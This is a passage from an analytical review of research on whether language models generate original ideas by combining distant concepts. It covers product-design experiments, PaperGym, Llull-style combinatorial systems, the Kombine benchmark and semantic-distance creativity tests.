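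The finished ideas could still provide a partial test. If models reach distant concepts on their own, the ideas they wrote without a source should draw on things far from the product. The examples in the earlier version don't obviously do so. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro designed a sofa that uses sensors to monitor the user's posture and vital signs and adjusts its firmness and temperature. A person given the same task proposed cushions that the user adjusts with a phone app. The model's sofa is more elaborate, but both ideas are familiar kinds of smart furniture. The researchers chose these examples only as illustrations, but the full set of ideas is public, so anyone could measure how far each idea is from its product.

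Part of the result may simply reflect that a source restricts what a model can propose. Without a source, a model can propose anything for a pair of sneakers, but with a sofa as the source, it has to use something about sofas. If a model's unrestricted ideas are already fairly original, a dull source will make its ideas less original, whether or not the unrestricted ones came from distant concepts. People's unrestricted ideas scored lower, so a dull source would reduce their originality less.

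### What people and models took from the source

People and models also used their sources differently. The paper's first author scored all 1,400 ideas produced with a source on a scale from 1 (copying only the source's appearance) to 5 (transferring a mechanism or an organizing principle with no visual resemblance). Most human ideas scored near the bottom of the scale, and most model ideas near the top. With a pickle as the source, many people proposed a car with bumpy, pickle-green paint, while a model proposed paint with tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches and prevent rust.

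In Gentner's terms, the models' designs are closer to analogy because they carry over a chain of causes. Ideas that scored as more structural also tended to be rated more original, by 0.14 points for each extra point on the structural scale for models and 0.06 for people. They also tended to be rated more useful, by 0.06 points for models and 0.21 for people.

All of this depends on scores from one coder, who also helped design the study. As a second check, Liu and colleagues looked up how strongly the words in each idea evoke the senses or bodily movement. People's words scored slightly higher than models' with a source (3.11 against 3.07) and slightly lower without one. This fits the manual scores, but the differences are tiny. Scores from a second coder who didn't know where the ideas came from would be more convincing.

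The models could also copy appearances, and whether they did depended on how the request was worded. In a preliminary test, models told to answer like a lazy person gave shorter ideas that were still mostly structural. When told to answer like an artist who pays attention to how things look, several models proposed pickle-green cars.

### Chosen papers against random papers

Liu and colleagues drew every source at random, so their experiment can't show whether a well-chosen source would have worked better. Choi and Song (2026) made that comparison for research ideas in *Read, Grep, and Synthesize*, using a system called PaperGym. They built a library of 1,167 short summaries, each describing a problem and a method, from 446 machine learning papers. The papers cover seven areas: language models, computer vision, systems that combine text and images, reinforcement learning, search and recommendation,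 speech, and robotics.

OpenAI's GPT-5 then proposed a method for each of 30 research problems under four conditions:

- **No material.** The model saw only the problem.
- **Same-domain material.** It also received the 21 summaries from the problem's own area that matched it best.
- **Cross-domain material.** GPT-5 first restated the problem in the vocabulary of each of the other six areas. The system then retrieved the three closest summaries for each version and for the original, up to 21 in total.
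- **Random material.** The system drew 21 summaries from the whole library, and the prompt told the model that they were random.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the methods two at a time and picked the more novel one. The table shows how often the method with cross-domain material won.

| Cross-domain material against | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of wins and losses | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
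| No material | 18 | 12 | 0 | 60% to 40% | 0.36 |
| Same-domain material | 20 | 9 | 1 | 67% to 30% | 0.06 |
| Random material | 14 | 16 | 0 | 47% to 53% | 0.86 |

None of these differences is significant at the 5 percent level. If the judge had flipped a coin for each of the 30 problems, one side would have won at least 18 times with probability

$$2 \sum_{i=18}^{30} \binom{30}{i} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{30} \approx 0.36$$

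With 30 problems, the p-value falls below 5 percent only with at least 21 wins. A test of this size would reliably detect only a large advantage.

Choi and Song conclude that models benefit from diverse material but don't reliably use the reason someone chose it. The evidence that diverse material helps is weak. They never compared random material directly with no material, so the claim rests on average novelty scores. These were 3.97 out of 5 with no material, 4.07 with same-domain material, and 4.13 with either cross-domain or random material. Most methods scored exactly 4, which leaves little room for differences.

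The second half depends on the near tie with random material. Given a result of 14 to 16, the true win rate for cross-domain material could be anywhere from about 30 to 65 percent. A repeat in which the model could revise low-scoring methods ended 15 to 15.

The random and cross-domain conditions also weren't very different. If the summaries are spread across the seven areas roughly as Choi and Song planned for the papers, 21 random draws will cover 6.6 areas on average, compared with seven in the cross-domain condition, so the random material was also diverse and cross-domain. In both conditions, GPT-5 also chose which summaries to use, citing about six of the 21 per problem, so even in the random condition it worked with the summaries that fit best rather than with truly random material.

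The cross-domain summaries were also not very well matched to the problems. A judge rated how easily each method could transfer to the problem, and the summaries averaged 1.73, where 1 meant unrelated and 2 meant that the two only shared a research area. This may be partly because the summaries were retrieved by embeddings. *Toward Auto-Research*, a 2026 paper on finding research ideas in networks of linked papers, argues that similar embeddings are "necessary but far from sufficient" for a real analogy. It also criticizes random pairing for assuming that two papers have a usable connection instead of checking for one. By that standard, neither condition in PaperGym tested a carefully checked analogy.

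One result does suggest that the choice of material mattered. With random material, eight of GPT-5's 30 methods cited at least one summary that they didn't use, compared with only one method with cross-domain material (p = 0.016). The cross-domain summaries were apparently easier to build in, though the judge didn't find the resulting methods more novel.

One of the 30 problems was how to adapt a common training method, in which a language model fills in hidden words, to networks, time series and sensor readings. When given cross-domain material, GPT-5 borrowed a technique from robotics for handling sensors that report at irregular times, and a rule from speech research that keeps the model's attention moving forward in time. The judge found this answer more novel than the one written without that material, but less coherent and less suited to the problem. Choi and Song add that researchers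 already use similar continuous-time techniques for irregular data, and that the judge's literature search missed this work.

Coherence fell with every kind of added material. It averaged 3.63 out of 5 with no material, 3.47 with same-domain material, and 3.33 with either cross-domain or random material. In direct comparisons of how well a method addressed its problem, the version with no material beat the cross-domain version 15 to 6, with nine ties.

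A larger problem is that all the material came from machine learning. Speech recognition and robotics are different specialties, but they share textbooks, conferences and much of their mathematics, and GPT-5 has almost certainly learned about both. They are much more closely related than a cactus and a backpack. The Duke surveys included more distant pairs but gave no separate ratings for them.

### Does the content of the material matter?

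In *How Context Injection Shapes Creativity in LLM-Generated Alternative Uses*, Wong, Goes and colleagues gave four open-weight models a simpler task: suggesting new uses for six household objects, such as a fork and a teapot. Some prompts included a short factual passage about the object itself, about something related or unrelated to it, or about a word drawn at random from a dictionary database. The same four models then rated the answers for novelty from 1 to 100.

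| Passage added to the prompt | Average novelty |
|---|---|
| None | 69.0 |
| About the object itself | 80.8 |
| About something related | 81.6 |
| About something unrelated | 81.1 |
| About a random word | 85.4 |

Random words raised novelty the most, but most of the gain appeared without any distant material. A passage about the object itself, such as one about forks for ideas about forks, raised novelty by almost 12 points on average. A random word added fewer than five points to that. Novelty also didn't rise steadily with distance. Passages on the least related words scored about the same as passages on closely related ones.

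The wording of the prompts may explain some of the difference. With a passage, the models were asked for "a new answer", while the basic prompt asked only for "an answer". *IDEAFix* (2026), a comparison of prompts based on established creativity methods, suggests that novelty depends more on explicit requests for "wild" or "unconventional" ideas than on the structure of the method. The researchers formed this hypothesis after seeing which prompts did best, and did not test it separately. The same concern applies to any experiment in which the prompt with distant material also asks more strongly for something new.

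The answers also show that a response can score high while barely connecting the things it joins. One random word was "virginal", an early keyboard instrument with plucked strings. A model suggested using a fork to pluck a virginal's strings, with the caveat that it wouldn't sound right. This is recombination, since it puts a fork and a virginal in the same sentence, but it transfers no system of relations from one to the other. Benchmarks such as Kombine, described in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), also ask models to join unrelated things but score usefulness as well.

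The content of random material affects at least the diversity of a model's ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) describes a test in which a model wrote product ideas after reading random descriptions of people (such as a nursing student who works night shifts), a random design constraint (such as that the product must fold flat into an envelope) or a random Shakespeare sonnet. Diversity, measured as 1 minus the average similarity between ideas, was 0.757 with the descriptions, 0.735 with the constraints and 0.686 with the sonnets. If random text helped only by adding noise, the sonnets should have worked as well as the descriptions. Unlike a sonnet, a description of a night-shift worker suggests needs that a product could meet.

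### Choosing the combination outside the model

Some systems leave the choice of concepts to separate software and use the language model only to write up the result. The idea of combining concepts mechanically goes back at least to the thirteenth century, when the philosopher Ramon Llull designed a device with rotating disks of concepts that a user could turn to produce every combination.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ramón Llull's Thinking Machine for Automated Ideation*, built a modern version of Llull's machine with three disks. From 7,483 conference papers, a language model extracted 682 themes, 633 research areas and 866 methods, enough for about 374 million combinations. Turning the disks to "less is more", "confidence calibration" and "Mamba" (a type of neural network) gave the title "Less Parameters, Better Calibration: Confidence-Aware Training for Mamba Architectures".

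Zhao and colleagues used random combinations as one version of their method rather than as a control for a better one. They compared 100 random combinations of concepts with 100 combinations of the most common concepts. They measured diversity as the number of different words in the titles divided by the total number of words. The random combinations scored 0.41 and the common ones scored 0.21. Much of that gap comes from how the combinations were chosen, because the random version used each concept at most once while the other kept combining the same few. Nobody rated the ideas for novelty or quality, so the comparison can't show which combinations were better.

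Zhao and colleagues also ran the process backwards, using a language model to break real papers down into a theme, an area and a method from the disks. This worked for 99.5 percent of the papers. Given only those three concepts, the model could produce a title similar to the original for just 16.4 percent. The first figure is partly circular because the concepts on the disks came from the same papers, and the second depends on a loose test of word overlap. Still, the gap suggests that almost any paper can be described as a combination afterwards, but that it is hard to tell from the combination alone what the paper did with it.

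*Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of a model each play a co-author of a published paper. In every round, the system plans a literature search, the copies propose ideas based on what it finds, and the best ideas go on to the next round. Chen and Zhang measured novelty as the share of ideas with no close match among the ten most relevant papers. Their system scored 13.3 percent, against 10.7 and 6.7 percent for two earlier systems.

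None of the experiments included random combinations, so the improvement could have come from the search, the extra rounds or the selection. A single copy of the model using the same search did better than the team on novelty and diversity, although the team's ideas won more quality comparisons. This suggests that the search contributed more to novelty than the team did.

But the model may not have used much of what the search found. Chen and Zhang traced the technical terms in one idea, about drones for disaster response, through three rounds.

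| Where the terms came from | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous version of the idea | 6 | 25 | 47 |
| Papers found by the search | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| The model itself | 36 | 31 | 10 |

Even in the first round, the model supplied four times as many terms as the search did. This is a single case that the researchers selected, but it is a reason not to assume that the material in a prompt explains the resulting idea. *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration* (2026) describes a similar system that picks other disciplines to borrow from. The paper compares its way of choosing a discipline with others, but not with choosing one at random.

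### A direct comparison with random combinations

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, did include a random control, and a fairly strict one. Their system looks for combinations that make sense but that researchers are unlikely to think of:

1. A language model breaks 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of technique, and software groups these into 273 recurring concepts.
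2. A small model learns which concepts tend to occur in the same paper. Its score for a set of concepts $S$ is called coherence.
3. Another small model learns what each author has worked on, and estimates how close a set of concepts is to the work of existing groups of authors. A set that is close to nobody's work has high unavailability.
4. The system ranks all 3,353,896 possible sets of three concepts by a weighted average of the two scores:

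$$F_\beta(S) = (1 - \beta)\, z_C(S) + \beta\, z_U(S)$$

Here $z_C$ and $z_U$ are the coherence and unavailability scores, rescaled to be comparable. Artiles and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.7, which gives more weight to unavailability, and kept the top 300 sets. For comparison, they drew 300 sets at random and had Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each choose 300 sets from the full list of concepts. Claude then wrote up every set as a research idea, so differences in the results should come from the choice of concepts.

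| Who chose the concepts | Effective number of different ideas | Human rating of quality | Wins in a tournament between ideas | Average rank of finished reports (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring system | 225 | 4.03 | 55.6% | 0.633 |
| Claude, one set at a time | 57 | 4.03 | 48.9% | 0.574 |
| Gemini, one set at a time | 97 | 3.68 | 54.4% | 0.495 |
| Random draw | 250 | 3.75 | 41.1% | 0.295 |

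Choosing at random gave the most diverse set of ideas, as expected. Claude's 300 choices included only 57 different ones, another example of the homogeneity that Jiang and colleagues measured. When Claude made all 300 choices in one long answer, 198 were different, which fits the earlier finding that asking for a list reduces repetition.

There are too few human ratings to show which method produced better proposals, since each average comes from just ten. Still, random sets of concepts did about as well as the sets Gemini chose. Claude could apparently turn almost any three concepts from this field into a respectable proposal.

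The random sets did clearly worse in the last column. For that comparison, an automated system tested ten ideas from each method in small experiments and wrote reports, which GPT-5.5 compared without being told which method they came from. So a random combination could look fine as a proposal and still do poorly when the system tried it. On a sample of ten pairs of reports, GPT-5.5 agreed with individual human experts 68 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58 percent of the time. The tournament in the fourth column is weaker evidence, because its judge was instructed to prefer plausible ideas that were unlikely to follow a familiar recipe, which is very close to the scoring system's own criterion.

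Another test needed no judge. Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025, had it list 10,000 promising sets of three concepts, and counted how many appeared in papers from 2025. Those papers used 2,424 sets. A random list of 10,000 should contain about 21 of them, while ranking by coherence alone found 762.

The concepts in most of those sets had already appeared together in earlier papers, so finding them again required no novelty. Of the 1,411 sets that were new in 2025, the coherence ranking found 29, compared with 12 expected by chance. Giving some weight to unavailability ($\beta = 0.4$) raised the count to 40. These numbers are small, but they are evidence that the choice of concepts to combine matters and that software can learn to choose them better than chance.

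The advantage had mostly disappeared by $\beta = 0.6$, where the system found 16 new sets. The ideas in the table above came from an even higher setting, 0.7. Artiles and colleagues argue that the least available combinations may take longer than a year to appear. That could be true, but this test still doesn't support the system's most unusual suggestions. Two of the researchers co-founded Tiptree, which develops research-discovery tools and paid for the work.

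As in PaperGym, every concept came from a single field, here research on language models. Artiles and colleagues restrict the method to subjects where new combinations of published ideas pose little risk. Their unavailability score can't distinguish a combination nobody has thought of from one researchers have avoided because it is dangerous.

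## Do models join ideas on their own, and how well do they do it?

A model that designs a backpack around a cactus is following an instruction to combine the two. Whether models also combine ideas without being told to, and how well they do it, are separate questions. A model could often combine ideas on its own but do it badly, or it might do it well only when asked.

### The same papers, different ideas

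In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the ideas that people and models developed from the same earlier papers. They collected 11,683 published papers, about half from machine learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers all the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and identified the earlier papers that had most directly shaped it, about six on average. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then each generated a new idea from the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers.

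Every idea had a motivation and a method. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini sorted the motivations into seven kinds, including contradictions in earlier results and unrealistic assumptions. A motivation counted as a bridge if it was based on the need to connect separate literatures or methods. The model also sorted the methods into seven kinds, including proofs, sets of measurements and new systems. A method counted as synthesis if its main step was to merge separate lines of work.

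| | People | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge as motivation, all papers | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Machine learning only | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% |
| *Nature Communications* only | 10.2% | 24.3–54.2% |
| Synthesis as method, all papers | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Machine learning only | 6.6% | 35.5–59.9% |
| *Nature Communications* only | 3.4% | 8.8–19.5% |

In both machine learning and the natural sciences, every model bridged ideas at least twice as often as people did, but the gap was much wider in machine learning.

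To compare whole distributions, Chen and colleagues used the total variation distance. If $P(c)$ is the share of human ideas with label $c$ and $Q(c)$ is the share of a model's ideas with that label, the distance is

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_c |P(c) - Q(c)|$$

This is the share of the model's ideas that would need a different label for the two distributions to match. For motivations, it ranged from 0.348 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.521 for GPT-OSS-120B. Bridges made up 64.2 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's motivations and 12.1 percent of people's. That difference equals the full 0.521, so bridges were essentially the only kind of motivation that GPT-OSS-120B used more often than people did.

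The labels seem fairly reliable. On a sample of 150 papers, two of the researchers agreed closely with GPT-5.4-mini's labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, they could see those labels when they made their judgments, and they had used the same 150 papers to refine the categories, so the agreement may be lower elsewhere.

Longer reasoning made the preference stronger. When Chen and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, bridges rose from 49.7 to 71.1 percent of its motivations and synthesis from 38.7 to 52.2 percent of its methods. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, bridges rose from 52.2 to 59.1 percent and synthesis from 22.5 to 30.7 percent. A chain of thought adds many random draws before the answer, yet the ideas became less varied in kind, so extra randomness was not enough to spread them out. Perhaps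 the chain lets a model go through the papers one by one and look for links, though that is a guess.

### The "integrate" template

Chen and colleagues also looked at how the ideas were built. They had GPT-5.4-mini rewrite each idea from humans, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a single sentence without the technical details, then recorded the sentence's main verb.

| Main verb | Human ideas | Model ideas |
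|---|---|---|
| Integrate | 2.35% | 34.2% |
| Unify | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| Replace | 9.13% | 0.92% |
| Decouple | 2.33% | 0.21% |

A typical model idea combines a popular technical concept with something closely related. One common example was multi-omics integration, which combines several kinds of molecular data about the same cells or patients. Model ideas accounted for 95 percent of this concept's appearances. People more often replaced one weak component of an existing method, or separated two mechanisms that earlier work had treated as one.

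Most of these bridges probably connect closely related work. The earlier papers in each set had all shaped a single later paper, so they usually came from the same specialty or neighboring ones. The prompt also told the models to use only those papers. The experiment therefore shows that models tend to connect the material they are given, but not whether they would look for ideas in distant fields. Most of these ideas also don't look like analogies in Gentner's sense, because they merge two methods instead of carrying relations from one to the other.

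Different models also tended to make similar connections. Ideas that Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote from the same papers had an average embedding similarity of 0.83. The human idea had a similarity of 0.72 to Qwen's and 0.78 to DeepSeek's. Random draws in two separate models wouldn't make their ideas similar, so the similar connections must come from the prompt or from what both models learned in training.

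A model that tends to join ideas can still do it well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used far more bridges than people did, but GPT-5.4-mini flagged only 0.1 percent of its ideas as superficial combinations, compared with 20.6 percent of Qwen3-8B's. GPT-5.4-mini also rated Claude's ideas slightly higher than the human ones for how precisely they identified the problem to solve (2.60 against 2.56 out of 3).

The human ideas were about equally close to several of the earlier papers, while the model ideas tended to be closer to one or two. This probably isn't a weakness of the models. The earlier papers were chosen because they had shaped the human idea, which gives people an advantage on this measure.

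### Would people's first ideas look the same?

The human ideas in this comparison come from finished papers, while each model idea was a first attempt. Dahl (2026) points out in a comment on the study that researchers abandon many ideas before publication, and that reviewers and funders reject others. A proposal to connect two literatures is easy to think of and easy to dismiss as obvious, so people may come up with such proposals as often as models do and then drop most of them. The comparison is therefore open to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that made it through a selection.

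Dahl doesn't estimate the size of the effect, because nobody knows what share of each kind of idea survives. But we can work out how strong the selection would have to be. Suppose a share $b$ of people's first ideas are bridges, and a bridge is $r$ times as likely as any other idea to reach publication. The share of bridges among published ideas is then

$$\frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1 - b)}$$

If half of all first ideas were bridges, $r$ would have to be about 0.14 to bring the published share down to 12.1 percent, which means a bridge would be about one-seventh as likely as other ideas to survive. If 64.2 percent of first ideas were bridges, as with GPT-OSS-120B, a bridge would have to be about one-thirteenth as likely to survive.

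That seems like a lot, since journals publish plenty of papers that apply one field's method to another field's problem. Milder selection is easier to believe but would explain less of the gap. If bridges survived half as often as other ideas, they would make up about 22 percent of people's first ideas, still well below the share for any of the models. So survivorship probably explains part of the gap, but I doubt it explains most of it.

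Dahl proposes a direct test in which researchers get the same sets of earlier papers and give their first ideas on the spot. Another option is to examine rejected submissions, abandoned drafts and unfunded proposals. The human ideas that Si and colleagues collected in 2024 could serve as a rough substitute, because most of the writers came up with theirs just for that study. Even this small set of 49 ideas could be enough to distinguish a true rate of bridges near 12 percent from one near 50 percent, since we would expect about six bridges in the first case and about 25 in the second.

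The way Chen and colleagues prepared the human ideas may also have widened the gap. Their instructions for extracting an idea from a paper called for a description of how it departed from earlier work. Such a description is more likely to mention replacing something than connecting things.

The prompt's wording may have encouraged bridges, because it described the model as a scientist "skilled at synthesizing ideas from existing literature" and asked for a motivation that would "synthesize the research gap". To check this, Chen and colleagues reran the whole test on two models with neutral verbs such as "generate" and "describe". Bridges fell from 5,807 to 5,247 of 11,683 ideas for Qwen3-8B but rose from 6,094 to 6,368 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the word "synthesize" was not the main cause of the bridges.

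Both prompts, however, gave the model a few papers and asked for one coherent idea based on them alone. That request invites a connection however neutral the verbs are. A stronger test would supply only one paper, or ask the model to find a false assumption, and then check whether it still proposed a bridge. Giving the models more detail didn't reduce the number of bridges. In a test on 1,000 of the papers, bridges increased from 456 to 551 for Qwen3-8B and from 489 to 521 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash when the models worked from summaries of the full texts instead of abstracts.

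Evidence from a different setup suggests that these small stacks aren't the only reason model ideas differ from published ones. Zhong and colleagues let models choose their own reading from between 30,000 and 95,000 papers in a field. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers that people published in the same fields in 2026. On average, the proposals matched the 2026 papers only 18 percent as well as those papers matched each other. The proposals shared problems and motivations with human papers much more often than concrete approaches or research plans. This experiment didn't count bridges, and Dahl's objection applies to it too because it used published papers as the human standard.

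### Novelty under constraints

Measuring how well models combine ideas requires tasks in which a combination can clearly succeed or fail. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) built an artificial task of this kind in *Combinatorial Creativity*. They trained small models on a network of made-up concepts, in which each link was labeled with a letter for its type of relation. The models saw only single links during training, then had to find a path from one concept to another that included certain letters and avoided others.

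A path with $h$ links, whose letters have frequencies $w_1, \dots, w_h$ in the network, gets the novelty score

$$N = \alpha_h h + \alpha_r \cdot \frac{1}{h} \sum_{i=1}^{h} -\log w_i$$

where $\alpha_h$ and $\alpha_r$ are weights that the researchers choose. Long paths and rare relations score higher. With both weights set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, a path of three links with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 scores 3 for its length and 2 for its average rarity, or 5 in total. The puzzles of Nagarajan and colleagues counted an output only as new or not new, whereas this formula measures how new it is.

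Utility is zero if the path breaks any rule, and otherwise it increases with the number of rules. A model's creativity score is the average of novelty times utility. The rules represent the requirements for a real research idea. For example, a required letter could represent a proper baseline, and a forbidden one an unrealistic assumption.

The paths became less novel as the researchers added rules. This trade-off appeared in models with 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters, and it was no smaller in the larger models. Schapiro and colleagues suggest it could explain why research ideas that look novel on paper do worse when people carry them out.

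I think that reads too much into the result. A new rule can only remove valid paths between two given concepts, so the most novel path left can be less novel than before but never more, even for a perfect solver. Some of the decline could come from the task itself, and we can't tell how much from the novelty of the models' own paths. The largest model was also thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones, so a trade-off that persists up to 100 million parameters may not persist at current sizes.

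### A whale and a mattress

The October 2026 version of the same paper, now titled *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, reports a completely different study. It introduces Kombine, a benchmark that uses real concepts and current models. Schapiro and colleagues chose 283 well-known things from 21 domains, such as the blue whale, jazz and the stock market. They paired things from different domains at random and used the pairs in three tasks, which they gave to 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and to 75 people.

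The first was to find *associations*, meaning chains of true facts that lead from one thing to the other. A dull but valid chain from the blue whale to the mattress would be that whales and sheep are both mammals, sheep grow wool, and wool fills some mattresses.

The second was to build an *analogy*. This takes two chains, one about each thing, with exactly the same relations in the same order. The answer must then take something that exists on only one side and invent a counterpart on the other. In an example from the paper, the vacuum cleaner on the mattress's side is matched with a "whale groomer drone" on the whale's, presumably because a whale collects parasites as a mattress collects dust and mites, and could also use something to remove them. This is close to Gentner's account of analogy, with an invention added at the end.

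The third task was *blending*, or fusing both things into one new concept. The answer had to include an abstract description that fits both things, which the paper calls a generic space, and a list of the new concept's properties. The list needed at least one property that comes from both things together and at least one that neither has alone. A mattress with a whale printed on it would fail, because the whale adds only decoration.

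The instructions use the cyborg as a model answer. Organisms and machines both contribute to its ability to regulate itself, organisms through homeostasis and machines through feedback. The instructions list replacing parts without time to heal as a property that neither has alone. This is odd, since an ordinary machine can do the same, and it suggests that such properties are hard to judge.

An answer earns points for utility if its facts are true and its structure is valid. It earns more for surprise when the things it connects are far apart in meaning, and more for originality when it uses uncommon concepts and relations. Analogies and blends also earn points for the quality of the invention. Three language models judge the parts that need judgment. On 150 such decisions, one of the researchers agreed with the majority of the judges 66 percent of the time, or 75 percent when the judges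 were unanimous. The judging is fairly noisy, because many of these decisions were yes-or-no and a guess would often have matched too.

The table gives some of the scores as percentages of the maximum.

| | Overall | Association | Analogy | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.2 | 45.4 | 55.4 | 64.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.4 | 45.6 | 61.1 | 56.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0 | 51.4 | 63.1 | 41.4 |
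| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.7 | 39.1 | 47.3 | 59.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.2 | 44.0 | 39.4 | 43.3 |
| Phi-4 (lowest model) | 17.4 | 21.9 | 26.0 | 4.4 |
| People | 13.7 | 14.7 | 19.1 | 7.4 |

Small differences between models mean little. The utility scores for analogy and blending move in steps of one thirtieth, so each model apparently answered 30 items per task. A success rate near one half then has a standard error of

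$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.09$$

or about nine percentage points. The order of the top few models could easily change in a repeat, and Claude Fable 5.1's place below the older Opus 4.6 may be partly bad luck.

Averages over all 35 models are steadier. The models gave valid associations 59.0 percent of the time, valid analogies 53.4 percent, and valid blends 43.4 percent. The main difficulty with blends was finding a generic space that fits both things, which Schapiro and colleagues call the abstraction bottleneck. They suggest that an analogy is easier because one thing already has a structure that the model can use to describe the other, while a blend needs a new description that covers both.

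However, some of the strongest models didn't have this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each produced a valid blend for 83.3 percent of the pairs, higher than their rates for analogies (70 and 60 percent). The weakness appears in an average across a mixed group that includes several older and smaller models, so it isn't a fixed limit of language models.

In 19.9 percent of cases, a model's invention included properties that another model had also invented. This happened more often between models from the same company, and more often in blends than in analogies. The overlap resembles the homogeneity that Jiang and colleagues found in ordinary chatbot answers. Some overlap is natural, though, because all the models worked from the same pairs. For example, cleaning is a fairly obvious property to give a whale that has been paired with a vacuum cleaner.

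Kombine doesn't show whether random sampling helps models join ideas, because Schapiro and colleagues didn't compare temperatures. They report a temperature of 0.9 for every model, with top-p and top-k turned off. It isn't clear how they applied that to Claude Fable 5.1, whose temperature is fixed. A run at a temperature near zero would be useful, at least for the open-weight models.

### Why did people score so low?

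People scored below the weakest model overall, although Phi-4 scored below people on blending and Kimi K2 scored below them on analogies. This fits Liu and colleagues' product experiment, in which models transferred mechanisms more often than people did. But the low human scores probably reflect trouble with the format at least as much as a lack of imagination.

Only 22.1 percent of people's associations, 32.9 percent of their analogies and 12.8 percent of their blends were valid. The other scores follow validity so closely that invalid answers apparently scored zero for surprise and originality too. If so, dividing each score by the share of valid answers gives a rough score for the valid answers alone. For associations, surprise is then about 63 for people and 66 for the average model, and originality is about 35 and 33. People therefore connected ideas about as far apart as the models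 did, but produced far fewer connections that met the rules.

Those rules are demanding. For instance, an analogy needs identical relation words at every step, so a good comparison with one mismatched verb would presumably fail. Language models have had a lot of practice with structured formats, which most people have never practiced. The participants also weren't scientists, artists or other specialists, who might have done better, as Schapiro and colleagues acknowledge.

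People and models also used different kinds of concepts in their associations. Models more often named people and places, such as Galileo or London, and connected them through authorship or study ("wrote", "named after"). People more often named physical objects, such as rocks and the sun, and connected them through movement ("drives", "leads to"). This may be partly because the prompt asked for rare and specific concepts, and a model can recall more names than most people can. Still, the difference suggests that a person and a model working together would produce a wider range of associations than either would alone.

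### Do tests of semantic distance predict anything?

Kombine takes a lot of work to run and score, so researchers often use quicker tests. In the Divergent Association Task, a test designed for people, the test-taker names ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. The score is based on the average semantic distance between the words:

$$\text{DAT} = \frac{100}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \left(1 - \cos(w_i, w_j)\right)$$

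where $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the embeddings of the words and usually only the first seven valid nouns count. A list such as "ocean, hammer, justice, laughter" does well, while "cat, dog, horse, cow" does badly.

A program can score well on semantic distance tests without any creativity. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* describes a simple greedy algorithm that picks words by their embedding distances. It scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, likewise found that models scored lower than two baselines with no creative ability. To separate creativity from noise, they proposed a conditional version that rewards novelty only when the answer is also appropriate. In this version, the nouns must also relate to a given word, such as "rock".

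A test that is easy to game could still be useful if models that score high on it also do well on real creative tasks. The first of these two papers checked this for 55 models by comparing several tests with seven benchmarks of creative writing, variety of answers, combining concepts (Kombine) and scientific ideas. Besides ordinary correlations, the researchers calculated how well each test predicted a benchmark beyond what general ability explained. This is the correlation between $X$ and $Y - \hat{Y}$, where $X$ is the test score, $Y$ is the benchmark score, and $\hat{Y}$ is the benchmark score predicted from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning.

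The table shows both figures for the Divergent Association Task and for Mednick's Remote Associates Test.

| Benchmark | Divergent: plain | Divergent: adjusted | Remote: plain | Remote: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena (writing) | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| EQ-Bench (writing) | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Mazur (writing) | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Hivemind (variety) | 0.30 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.12 |
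| NoveltyBench (variety) | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Kombine (combining concepts) | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| LiveIdeaBench (scientific ideas) | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The Divergent Association Task predicts scores on all three creative writing benchmarks, and general ability doesn't fully explain this. These three correlations are the only ones in the table that are statistically significant after adjusting for general ability. The Remote Associates Test mostly measures general ability. It correlates with all three writing benchmarks and with Kombine, but none of these correlations is significant after the adjustment. Nakajima and colleagues' conditional version of the Divergent Association Task should have been an improvement, but its overall score didn't significantly predict any of the seven benchmarks.

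Some benchmarks leave little for a creativity test to add. Scores on Arena, where users vote on pieces of writing, have a correlation of 0.87 with MMLU-Pro. Even a test that predicted Arena perfectly would therefore have an adjusted correlation of only

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.87^2} \approx 0.49$$

The Divergent Association Task's 0.39 is quite high by that standard.

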